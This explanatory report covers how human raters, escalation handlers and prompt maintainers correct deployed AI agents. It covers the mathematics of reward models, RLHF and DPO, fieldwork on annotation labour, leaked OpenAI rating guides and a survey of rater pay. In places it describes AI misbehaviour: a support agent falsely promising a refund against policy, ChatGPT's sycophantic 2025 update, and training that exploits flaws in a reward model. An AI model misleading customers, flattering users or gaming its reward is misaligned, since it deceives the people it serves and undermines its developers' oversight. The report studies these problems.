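# The workers who correct AI agents after release, and what their feedback teaches

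## The workers who correct AI agents and how a correction reaches the model

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for people using software tools. It may answer a shop's customers, look up their orders or change a booking. Companies release these agents with faults, and people keep correcting the agents for as long as they are in use. Three jobs cover most of that work. A rater is paid to judge the agent's outputs, a few at a time. An escalation handler takes over cases that the agent could not or should not finish. A prompt maintainer edits the standing instructions and reference documents that the agent reads before it replies.

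Some of these corrections change the model itself, while others go only into a text file or a quality report. The difference matters for understanding which values an agent picks up from the people who correct it.

"Values" here means stable patterns in what an agent favours, refuses or says. Writers on the subject use the word loosely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that engineers use "value" for a numerical estimate of future reward, while people who discuss AI ethics mean a moral principle, and that papers often mix the two. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, complains that developers present narrow service goals as "human values". Defining values by behaviour avoids both problems. Anyone can look for a pattern by giving an agent many different cases, without deciding whether the agent holds anything like a conviction.

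### One refund, three workers

Suppose an online shop refunds headphones returned within 30 days and gives only store credit after that. A customer asks for a refund on day 45, and the shop's AI support agent replies that one is on its way. All three workers could encounter this case.

The rater finds the conversation in an annotation queue, where model outputs wait for paid workers to rate, rank or rewrite them. The screen shows the customer's message, two candidate replies and the guidelines, which are the written rules for judging. Reply A explains the 30-day limit and offers credit. Reply B promises the refund. The rater marks A as better, which produces only a preference label, a record that a rater judged one output better than another. In some queues, a reviewer then checks and scores the rater's work. Getting this case right depends largely on whether the screen also shows the shop's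 policy, because without it B looks like the kinder answer.

Raters seldom work directly for the laboratory whose model they judge. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes two kinds of go-between: open marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where employers post small paid tasks, and data companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit workers only for labeling. Some data companies recruit through subsidiaries with other names. Kenyan workers on one such platform, Remotasks, did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, and their projects had code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". Most raters handle general material, but a smaller group of doctors, lawyers and other specialists judge outputs in their own field.

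An escalation handler usually works for the shop or for a call-centre firm it hires. The handler sees far more than the rater does: a live customer, the order history, the policy, and the promise the agent has already made. The handler's job is to settle the case, and any training data is a by-product. The handler may write a new reply that apologises and offers the credit, or may pay the refund after all because the shop's own agent promised it and the customer is angry. Paying the refund may be good service, but anyone who later uses the record to train the agent will find a refund on day 45 and no sign that it was an exception.

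An engineer, product manager or support lead at the company that runs the agent often maintains its prompt alongside other duties. The maintainer reads complaints and transcripts, then adds a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a deployed model before each conversation), such as "Never promise a refund on an order older than 30 days. Offer store credit." The maintainer sees many cases at once but has to summarize them in a single rule.

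### From a preference label to a changed model

A single label has almost no effect on its own, so developers collect labels in bulk. Chalkidis notes that Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the original model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

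A rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the labels to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A leads by one point, P is 0.73, and if it leads by two, P is 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

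Training applies this rule in reverse, working from choices to scores. For each label, the training program computes a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the reward model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce it. If the reward model at first scores the refund promise one point above the honest reply, it gives the rater's choice of the honest reply a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The adjustment raises the honest reply's score relative to the refund promise's. Once the honest reply leads by two points, the loss is down to 0.13, and further labels of the same kind change the scores much less.

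The rater's reason for preferring a reply doesn't reach the reward model. A reply may have won because it follows the policy, or because it is longer or more polite. The reward model learns whatever features separate chosen from rejected replies across the whole collection. Developers sometimes ask raters for more than a choice, then discard most of the extra information. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine replies and also ticked boxes, including one for content inappropriate in a customer assistant. OpenAI's researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine replies make 36) and dropped the ties, and Chalkidis found no mention of special use of the boxes. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let raters state how strongly they preferred a reply, but threw out the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength of each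 preference, training the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was strong.

A label is also only a comparison between two replies. Lambert stresses that the chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If both replies promise the forbidden refund and the rater honestly picks the more courteous one, that choice still raises the score of a reply that breaks the policy.

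In the RLHF step itself the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes this loop for ChatGPT, with several reward signals that its developers weigh against each other. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for raters, though, and hard training against it will find replies that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible result under that penalty has an exact form:

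q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply. The starting model gives the reply probability p(y | x), and the trained model gives it probability q(y | x). The reward model's score for the reply is r(x, y), and the positive number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The notation exp(t) means e raised to the power t. Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

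Lambert derives the formula in a few lines. The goal of training is to maximise the average of r − β log(q / p) over the replies that the trained model writes, where the second term is the penalty. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(q / p) − r / β. Apart from a constant, that average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance, between q and the right-hand side of the formula. The divergence is zero only when the two are equal. In practice, training stops before they are.

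The refund case shows how lowering β strengthens the effect of a score difference. The starting model might promise the refund nine times out of ten and give the honest reply once, with the honest reply scoring two points higher. With β at 1, training would multiply the odds of the honest reply by e², about 7.4, raising its share from 10 to 45 percent. The share would rise to 86 percent with β at 0.5, and to 99.7 percent with β at 0.25. The same multiplication applies to unintended score differences. For example, a 0.2-point lead for a more flattering tone also multiplies the odds by 7.4 when β is 0.1.

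Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the two formulas and trains the model directly on the same pairs labelled by raters, using the model's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. Alibaba used DPO for Qwen 2.

### Rewrites, prompt edits and ratings that only measure

The escalation handler's reply can also train the model more directly, through supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair the customer's message with the rewritten answer and train the model to predict that answer one word fragment at a time. This gives the model an example to copy but none to avoid, whereas RLHF works on whole replies and also makes bad ones less likely. Lambert says RLHF carries over far better to new kinds of task.

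A single rewrite can serve both methods if someone keeps the agent's original reply, because the two replies can be used as a pair. Meta did something similar for Llama 3. Its raters could edit the reply they had chosen, and the edited version was then ranked above the chosen reply, which was ranked above the rejected one. Airbnb's support system collects comparable feedback from staff during live work. But companies don't have to train on what their handlers write, so a careful rewrite may help one customer and then go unused in a ticket archive.

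The prompt maintainer's line needs no training. The agent reads it at the start of the next conversation and, if it follows instructions well, no longer promises refunds after day 30. Because the model's weights haven't changed, the old behavior returns if the line is deleted.

A company may also collect ratings without training on them. For example, it may pay raters to score a sample of conversations each week and use the average to see whether the agent is getting worse. These scores can still affect which version of the agent the company releases. Before the ChatGPT update of April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but test users liked it and the company released it.

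| Route | Time to take effect | Who meets the change | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels, reward model, RLHF | Weeks or months | Everyone who uses the retrained model | More training, or a return to an older version |
| Rewritten answers, fine-tuning | Days or weeks | Users of the fine-tuned model, often one company's customers | More training, or a return to an older version |
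| Edit to a prompt or reference document | Minutes or hours | Users of the agents that read the text | Another edit |
| Ratings for measurement | At the next release decision, if at all | Users of whichever version the company picks | A different release decision |

OpenAI finished rolling out that same update on a Friday and by Sunday had decided that the model was too eager to please. Staff changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours even though that version already existed. Collecting new labels takes much longer. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early batches partly wasted on calibration and the team hoping to see the model improve by week four or five. Teams have to book labels in sought-after fields such as mathematics weeks ahead.

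The table simplifies how long corrections last. A prompt rule is easy to remove, but it can last longer than the model, since the shop may switch to a new model and keep its instructions. Later training can erase a label's effect, even though that effect is hard to separate from the rest of the weights, unless the developers save the label and use it again for the next model.

The 30-day limit applies to only one shop, so the natural place for it is a prompt. A general-purpose model trained on thousands of labels like the rater's could not learn 30 days as a rule for all shops. It might learn to check a policy before making a promise, or it might equally learn to refuse refunds that customers are entitled to. Both habits fit the labels, so only tests on new cases would show which one the model had learned.

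### Where AI feedback and scoring guides stand

A model can now do much of the rater's job through AI feedback, in which it rates answers in place of a human, usually by following written principles or a scoring guide. Anthropic introduced an influential version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and developers fine-tune on the revisions. In the second, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and developers train a reward model on those picks. Both ways of changing the weights therefore now have a version that uses model feedback instead of human feedback. The method spread in large part because it costs less. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's label costs under a cent.

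In the laboratories' recent documents, human judgment enters earlier in the process, when people write principles for the models. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company concedes that training is imperfect and asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality" in mind. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

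Ordinary judgments can feed back into such documents. In August 2025 OpenAI reported an exercise in which each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each, explained their choices and wrote their own scoring criteria. Staff used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec. Unlike an ordinary annotation queue, the exercise took account of people's reasons as well as their choices.

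Scoring guides, which developers often call rubrics, spell out how a general document applies to a single case. In an example on OpenAI's alignment blog, a system prompt tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the one-sentence guide for this case, one haiku passes and anything else fails. A grader model uses the guide to judge replies. OpenAI's researchers write that the Model Spec should be enough for the grader in theory, but that in practice the guide makes its verdicts more accurate and takes people little time to write or check.

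That example concerns evaluation, but developers also use such guides to produce rewards in training, for tasks where no simple test can establish the right answer. Lambert reproduces instructions for science questions that call for 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question, with negative weights for common mistakes. The instructions are written for a model, so a model may write the guide and the worker may only check it.

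For the refund case, a worker could write, "An ideal reply offers store credit and promises no refund after day 30." The worker writes this once, and the grader applies it to every reply. If the worker types 60 by mistake, every grade is skewed in the same direction, which is a systematic bias. If twenty raters each misread the policy occasionally, their mistakes would be closer to random error, with no consistent direction. Lambert offers a rule of thumb, based on practice rather than measurement, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Human raters can also share a bias, for instance if they all work without the policy on the screen.

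AI feedback has not replaced paid raters. Anthropic still describes using workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour) in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Lambert reports that leading laboratories regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside them knows how they mix it with AI feedback.

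### Paid correction and users' ratings

Customers also correct agents, mostly by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In the refund case, a customer who has just read that the money is on its way would probably press thumbs-up, while a rater who knows the policy would mark the same reply as worse.

Raters get pay and guidelines, and someone may check their work. Users have a stake in the answer, follow no guidelines and rate only when they feel like it. But they know whether the answer solved their problem, which a rater cannot see.

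According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. The April 2025 update added another reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good judgment. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

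The distinction between rater and customer is less clear when a rater plays the customer. For Llama 2 and for Anthropic's 2022 work, raters wrote their own messages to the model and then chose between the replies. Lambert describes it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, and he traces the question to the researcher John Schulman. Someone who has just stated an opinion may favour the reply that agrees with it, whether or not they are paid to rate.

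### What laboratories disclose about their raters

Public knowledge of who does this work comes largely from a few early papers. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, including how the companies hire raters and what they do with the labels. The 2022 InstructGPT paper covers many of these questions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. It screened them partly on how well they agreed with its researchers, and it published the labeling guidelines. About half of the contractors were in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, and three quarters were under 35.

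Anthropic's paper of the same year describes a different workforce, based entirely in the United States and 68 percent white. Its researchers did not select raters for agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Two of the best-documented early collections came from different populations working under different rules, so the "human preferences" they recorded may not match.

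Later documents contain much less. Chalkidis found no further information on hiring or screening for GPT-4 and its successors, and none at all for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic's September 2026 system card has one short paragraph on its crowd workers, which includes a commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces but no headcount, countries, pay rates or guidelines. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the earlier Claude 4 card, in which the company lists data from labeling services and paid contractors separately from the data of users who opted in. This confirms that Anthropic uses both sources, but not how much data comes from each.

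Not knowing what guidelines raters were given matters more than not knowing how many raters there are. To tell whether a released model's habit came from its raters, an outsider would need to compare the model's behaviour with what the developers told the raters to reward. Lambert says outsiders cannot make this comparison because commercial work is closed. OpenAI's Model Spec describes what the company wants from its models, but outsiders cannot see how the company turns it into instructions for raters. They also do not know whether raters follow those instructions or their own values.

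## Fieldwork on who decides what a label says

Some researchers have gone into the companies where people label data to watch the work, interview the staff and, in a few cases, do the job themselves. This fieldwork can show who wrote the rule behind a label, who explained it, who checked the answer and what happened when people disagreed, but not what a model learned from the label. Annotation firms usually let researchers in only under non-disclosure agreements that keep clients and their models secret, so researchers can't follow the data after the firm delivers it.

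The workers in these studies are called annotators. Most labelled images, sound or text, and few judged a chatbot's replies. Their work only partly resembles a rater's, which limits how far the findings apply to AI agents.

### Three projects in Sofia and Buenos Aires

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on 24 interviews and several weeks of observation at two annotation firms in June and July 2019. The Buenos Aires firm employed around 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia firm had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers also interviewed managers at firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and four people at a Berlin company that buys labelled images, though not from any of these firms.

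In Sofia, a client wanted software to recognise faces in phone photos. The client's guidelines fitted in an email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and choose a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnic groups, which included "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The researcher asked how anyone could tell from a photo whether a woman was over 65. Ali, an annotator who also managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" None of the other annotators had asked him about it. Eva, the firm's founder, said that when in doubt they would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say".

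Ali also ran a project in which annotators outlined damage to cars in photographs. He knew the rules well enough to call people into the office when their outlines were sloppy, but he did not know what the labels were for. Eva thought the client probably worked for insurance companies.

The Buenos Aires firm took on a job that came with no categories. A potential client sent video from a petrol station to several firms, asked each to count and classify the vehicles, and planned to hire the best. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first hour together. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups and SUVs, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own class. The chance to use their own judgment made them uneasy. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the quality analyst.

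Miceli and colleagues conclude that annotators end up asking what the client would want instead of what the picture contains. They explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a way of classifying things that people then accept as natural. The petrol station example supports their description of how annotators work better than it supports this explanation. In any trade, a firm bidding for a contract would try to guess what the buyer wants, and several annotators said that clear rules simply made the work easier. The researchers also say they picked firms with visible hierarchies and vulnerable workers partly because they expected power to be visible there.

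### From the client's plan to the reviewer's check

Miceli and Posada's follow-up study, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), traces the chain in more detail. Between 2019 and 2021, they collected 210 sets of guidelines and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people at companies that order labels. The research covered three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela and an Argentine firm they call Alamo. Alamo is the Buenos Aires firm from the earlier study, and Nati and Eva reappear with some of the same remarks. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) likewise places both studies in a single Argentine organisation. The two studies therefore count as one observation of that firm, and the new evidence comes mainly from the platforms and the guidelines.

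Labeling guidelines start from a business plan. Dean, a machine learning engineer at a German company, said that his company's customers decide what they want and the engineers turn that into requirements for labels. Anything that doesn't fit the guidelines counts as "noise". Some guidelines defined hate speech as attacks on a "protected attribute", a category from US law, and Miceli and Posada suspect that the clients were concerned about legal risk. Another set had workers judge whether social media posts were "building awareness", which meant promoting a brand or product and excluded posts mainly about the author's life. Clients are often far from the workers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), produced with an NGO and a union of African data workers, maps 17 firms that operate in 43 African countries and serve mostly North American and European clients.

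Managers then interpret the guidelines. At Alamo, a project manager or team leader usually received them first and held a meeting for "criteria alignment", to make sure everyone thought the same way. Managers and team leaders also helped write the guidelines for the firm's largest client, an e-commerce corporation. One platform, which the study calls Tasksource, used Latin American coaches and an unpaid week-long "boot camp". A worker named Cecilia remembered being advised there to "think like a machine and not like a human".

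Reviewers enforce the result, and the most detailed account of how they do it comes from China. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on the first author's nine weeks as an intern in an annotation centre and on interviews with 16 workers. An annotator's labels went to a reviewer, who sent them back if there were too many errors. The labels then went to a quality inspector and finally to staff appointed by the client, who sometimes also tested the data with an algorithm. Clients typically demanded accuracy above 95 percent, and Zimo, who had worked as both annotator and reviewer, said, "Accuracy means meeting clients' requirements."

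A high target matters most for debatable items. At a target of 98 percent, a batch of 1,000 labels can pass with up to 20 rejections. Suppose the guidelines leave 50 items open and the annotator disagrees with the reviewer on half of them. If the annotator followed their own opinion, the reviewer would reject 25 labels, and the batch would fail even if every other label were right. Zhang's team later published a fuller study based on nine months of fieldwork, *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It treats accuracy as something that workers perform for clients, with much hidden labour, because the data are more ambiguous than the targets allow.

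On the platforms in Miceli and Posada's study, software did most of the checking of workers' answers. It showed workers the same item again and penalised a changed answer. It also inserted check items whose answers the platform already had. According to the workers, it compared their answers with other people's too, and took the most common one as correct. Only the check items directly test for the client's view. Repeating an item rewards consistency, and comparing workers rewards agreement with the majority, whose view may differ from the client's policy.

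A label can also depend on a reviewer's habits instead of the client's judgment. Di Wu studied ENABLE, a Chinese organisation whose annotators labelled audio clips. Semafor's *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built* reports that several of them often heard something different from what the quality reviewers heard. They trained themselves to hear the clips as the reviewers did, and their work passed. "There is no standard," one of them told Wu. The client might not have agreed with the reviewers.

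The same thing could happen in the refund case. Suppose the only guideline for raters is to prefer the more helpful reply, and a manager explains that customers find a refund helpful. A rater who prefers the honest reply remembers that the reviewer sent back a similar choice last week, and marks the false promise as better. The reward model then receives a preference for breaking the shop's policy that the client never asked for and the rater doesn't share.

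### Open cases and unheard objections

Guidelines tend to cover the easy cases. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech on a platform called Workerhub, said the examples in the guidelines were simpler than the real posts, so he had to work out the context himself. If the client disagreed with his answer, it counted as wrong. He thought a line such as "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the client's rules, though a Latino would read it differently.

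Some guidelines tell workers to ignore ambiguity. For a search query with several meanings, such as "apple", workers were to consider only the dominant meaning unless they had a compelling reason to do otherwise. But the dominant meaning in the United States may not be dominant in Venezuela. Even the names of household objects caused mistakes. Yolima, a Tasksource worker, made most of hers on parts of the bathroom, because the platform used a different label for what she called a shower.

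In a firm, annotators can ask someone about difficult cases. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, took annotators' questions to the team leader, who took them to the quality department, which could ask a contact at the client's company. She said that on one project she had felt entirely sure of her reading until the client rejected it, and she then decided that she "had been wrong all along". Neither she nor the researchers mention anyone asking whether the client was wrong.

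Platform workers have no such route, so they ask each other. They run groups on Facebook, WhatsApp and Discord, where they warn each other about faulty tasks and share Spanish guides to the English guidelines, which many of them can't read easily. One guide to a hate speech task offered the tips its author considered most important "to avoid being banned". These guides translate the client's definitions and add the workers' own explanations and examples. If many workers follow the same guide, its author's interpretation may become the majority answer, which the software then enforces.

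A question about which label to use can therefore reach the client, at least from within a firm, but an objection to the labels themselves seldom does. Miceli and Posada found that concerns at Alamo passed through layers of managers and hardly ever reached clients. The Venezuelan workers generally couldn't send clients feedback, although one platform, Clickrating, let them comment on some tasks. In Sofia, an intern named Anna suspected that clients would prefer a firm that "doesn't ask too many questions".

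Recent interviews suggest that little has improved. Fan Yang's *An AI job boom?* (2026) draws on interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, from a project that is still under way. Workers often don't know which company they are labelling for, or whether a person or an AI agent assesses their work, and they have little chance to appeal. Ten interviews can't establish how common this is, but workers can hardly object to a client's rules if they don't know who the client is. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems and found that these practitioners are beginning to engage with annotators, though with a good deal of friction.

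Listening to annotators makes commercial sense. Clients told Miceli and Posada that firms delivered better data than platforms, partly because clients could talk to the firms' project managers and adjust the work as it went along. Guidelines also change. One client that wanted street scenes labelled for driving had a single label for pedestrians, then added a separate one for people lying on benches or on the ground. Annotators who see thousands of such scenes are well placed to notice what a rule leaves out.

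### Whose values a label records

All this makes a fair case that labels reflect the client's values more than the worker's. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025. They argue that annotators often comply rather than give their honest opinion because they can lose pay for disagreeing, and that the resulting consensus is partly a product of this pressure.

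Yet their review also contains some of the best evidence that guidelines and reviewers do not remove personal judgment entirely, because it cites studies in which workers' backgrounds affected their labels. In one study of Twitter posts by vulnerable people in Chicago, students consistently saw less aggression than members of the community, who flagged more posts because they wanted to protect their neighbours. Other research found that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group.

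Both findings can be true. Workers' backgrounds may matter most where the rules are loose and nobody checks closely, and matter little where a reviewer sends back every unusual answer. An observer in an office can't test this, because it would take an experiment that varied how strictly answers were checked while keeping the items the same.

*Good for tech* (Wu, 2023) gives evidence of discretion from inside a workplace. It describes disabled annotators in China who needed trained judgment to deal with ambiguous smart-home data and elusive rules. *Annotating with care for care*, an essay from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, similarly calls annotation "a complex form of meaning-making". But annotators can be skilled without being independent. The annotators who learned to hear like their reviewers used a great deal of skill to reproduce someone else's judgment.

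The Sofia annotators agreed with their client and found the face categories obvious. Miceli and colleagues take this as a sign that the client's classification had come to seem natural to them. They may be right, but the argument is hard to test, because it treats both complaints and agreement as evidence that the client imposes its view. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. They point out that annotators can agree because they all misread a concept in the same way, which could easily happen after an alignment meeting.

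A direct test would record both the answer the worker submits for each item and the answer the worker believes is right. Neither of the Miceli studies did this, and Gonzalo's example is about the closest they come. The claim is therefore safest for items that the guidelines or a past correction clearly cover. For other items, the label is better described as the worker's guess about what the checker will accept, influenced by the worker's own background. The checker may be the client, a reviewer or a majority of other workers, and these may have different values.

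### From labelled images to rated agents

| Study | Where and when | Evidence | Work observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli and colleagues | Buenos Aires and Sofia, 2019 | Observation, 24 interviews | Labelling images and video |
| Miceli and Posada | Alamo and three platforms in Venezuela, 2019–2021 | 210 sets of guidelines, 55 interviews, observation | Images, text, content moderation, search results |
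| Zhang and colleagues | China, 2023–2024 | Nine weeks as an intern, 16 interviews | Speech, images and generative AI |
| Yang | China and Australia, 2026 | Ten interviews so far | Mostly images and audio |

Few of these workers did anything close to rating an AI agent. The closest example is a Clickrating task in which workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions, which is effectively a preference label. Alamo's staff confirmed or corrected the decisions of a model that moderated an online marketplace. For another task, a social media company had workers play the assistant, answering users from a prepared set of facts.

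The chain of command probably carries over better than the details of the work. Omnia's *'Never Again'* (2024) quotes the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky, who published the study *Cleaning up data work* that year, on the growth of AI training work in the United States. He sees it as part of a wider trend of "traditional outsourcing companies" increasingly organising data work. That arrangement comes with managers, reviewers and inspectors, whatever the material.

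It is less clear what those reviewers can check when two polite replies to a customer may be equally good, whereas the outline of a dented door has a more or less correct position. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement between annotators does not necessarily mean much when the task is to state a preference. Without a right answer to enforce, a reviewer might leave raters alone or might enforce a personal taste, as at ENABLE. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly for agreement, but Anthropic did not select its raters that way. One set of guidelines in Miceli and Posada's collection contained both the line "We value your individual opinion" and a warning that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be banned without pay.

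The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Milagros Miceli co-wrote both Latin American studies and the 2025 paper on China, and Tianling Yang worked on the 2020 study and both Chinese papers. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own experience, has backing from the three institutes where Miceli works, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices*. Letting workers set the questions can reveal problems that a visiting academic would miss, though a collection of personal accounts can't show how common those problems are. Wu and Fan Yang are outside this group of co-authors, and their findings on reviewers and appeals are consistent with the group's.

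Since the earliest of these studies, models have also begun to influence what a label says. Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards having workers verify labels that a model has proposed, which tends to pull the workers' judgment towards the model's. In China, Zhang's team saw workers defer to machine outputs as a possible source of the right answer. When a model proposes the label or assesses the work, raters have reason to learn what that model will accept, just as Wu's annotators learned to hear as their reviewers did.

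## Worker surveys, leaked documents and press investigations

Evidence about the people who judge today's chatbots comes more from the workers themselves than from fieldwork, through a trade union's survey, internal documents leaked to journalists, and interviews. These sources show what current annotation work involves and how much it pays. They also overrepresent people with complaints, since satisfied raters have little reason to risk their jobs by talking to a reporter.

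### What OpenAI asks its raters to reward

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media revealed Project Lily, in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system, real users' prompts and someone who works with the prompts.

A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads what the user wrote, sometimes a whole conversation. The dashboard hides the username but may show a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and occasionally where they live. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want and evaluates several replies. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) gives the scoring rules. For each of four replies to a prompt, the contractor marks at least three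 passages, explains why they work or fail, and scores the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

This provides much more information than a choice between two replies, because every prompt produces at least twelve explained passages. The value of the explanations depends on how OpenAI uses them. OpenAI could turn the four scores into as many as six preference labels, but the explanations would then go unused, like the boxes that InstructGPT's raters ticked. They would be more useful to someone writing a scoring guide for a grader model.

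According to the instruction guides, a good reply should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help and sound "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Cox reports that the contractors are also training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. Miranda adds that ChatGPT should avoid phrases that suggest personal experiences, and that the guide gives using too many emojis for the context as an example of a typical fault. OpenAI has strong reasons to care about flattery, since several lawsuits allege that its over-agreeable 4o model contributed to users' suicides.

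If these ratings make ChatGPT less flattering, the change will reflect OpenAI's policy more than the contractors' own taste. As with the promised refund, it may also go against what users reward with a thumbs-up. Contractors can easily apply the rule about personal experiences by looking for phrases like "when I was a child". Rating a response as "appropriately warm" takes much more judgment, because they have to decide where warmth turns into flattery.

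The three-passage minimum gives contractors in a hurry an incentive to comment on style instead of checking facts. They must mark three passages even when a reply's only fault is a wrong tax rule. An emoji takes seconds to find and explain, but the tax rule may take ten minutes to check. If contractors meet the quota with remarks about style, the feedback will contain more about tone than accuracy. This is an inference from the rule, and confirming it would require counting what contractors mark.

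OpenAI told 404 Media that a version of its Privacy Filter model removes personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human readers. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who opt in, and said it removes account identifiers first.

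Some ChatGPT users clearly expect no human to read their conversations, because they ask the chatbot to keep what they write secret. Such frank conversations are valuable for training because raters who invent their own messages, as Llama 2's did, may never think of the things people confide to a chatbot in private. But the guide also tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns. If those tasks then leave the ordinary queue, the ratings will be least informative about the conversations in which flattery could do the most harm.

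The core of the story is secure because OpenAI described how it prepares conversations for its contractors and didn't deny that they read them. The details rest on documents that only the journalists have seen. Cox quotes none of the users' prompts, to protect sources, so outsiders can't check how the guide applies to an actual conversation. Still, the leak partly fills a gap that Lambert complained about, because outsiders now know some of what one laboratory tells its raters to reward. They still can't trace ChatGPT's habits back to those instructions.

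### Pay, waiting and the clock

The best numbers on working conditions come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their job titles included search quality rater, LLM evaluator, content writer and internet safety evaluator, so only some rated chatbots.

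The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year for someone who works all 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce effective pay from $15 an hour to just under $12. Workers in that position have good reason to accept any task that appears, including those they are not well equipped to judge.

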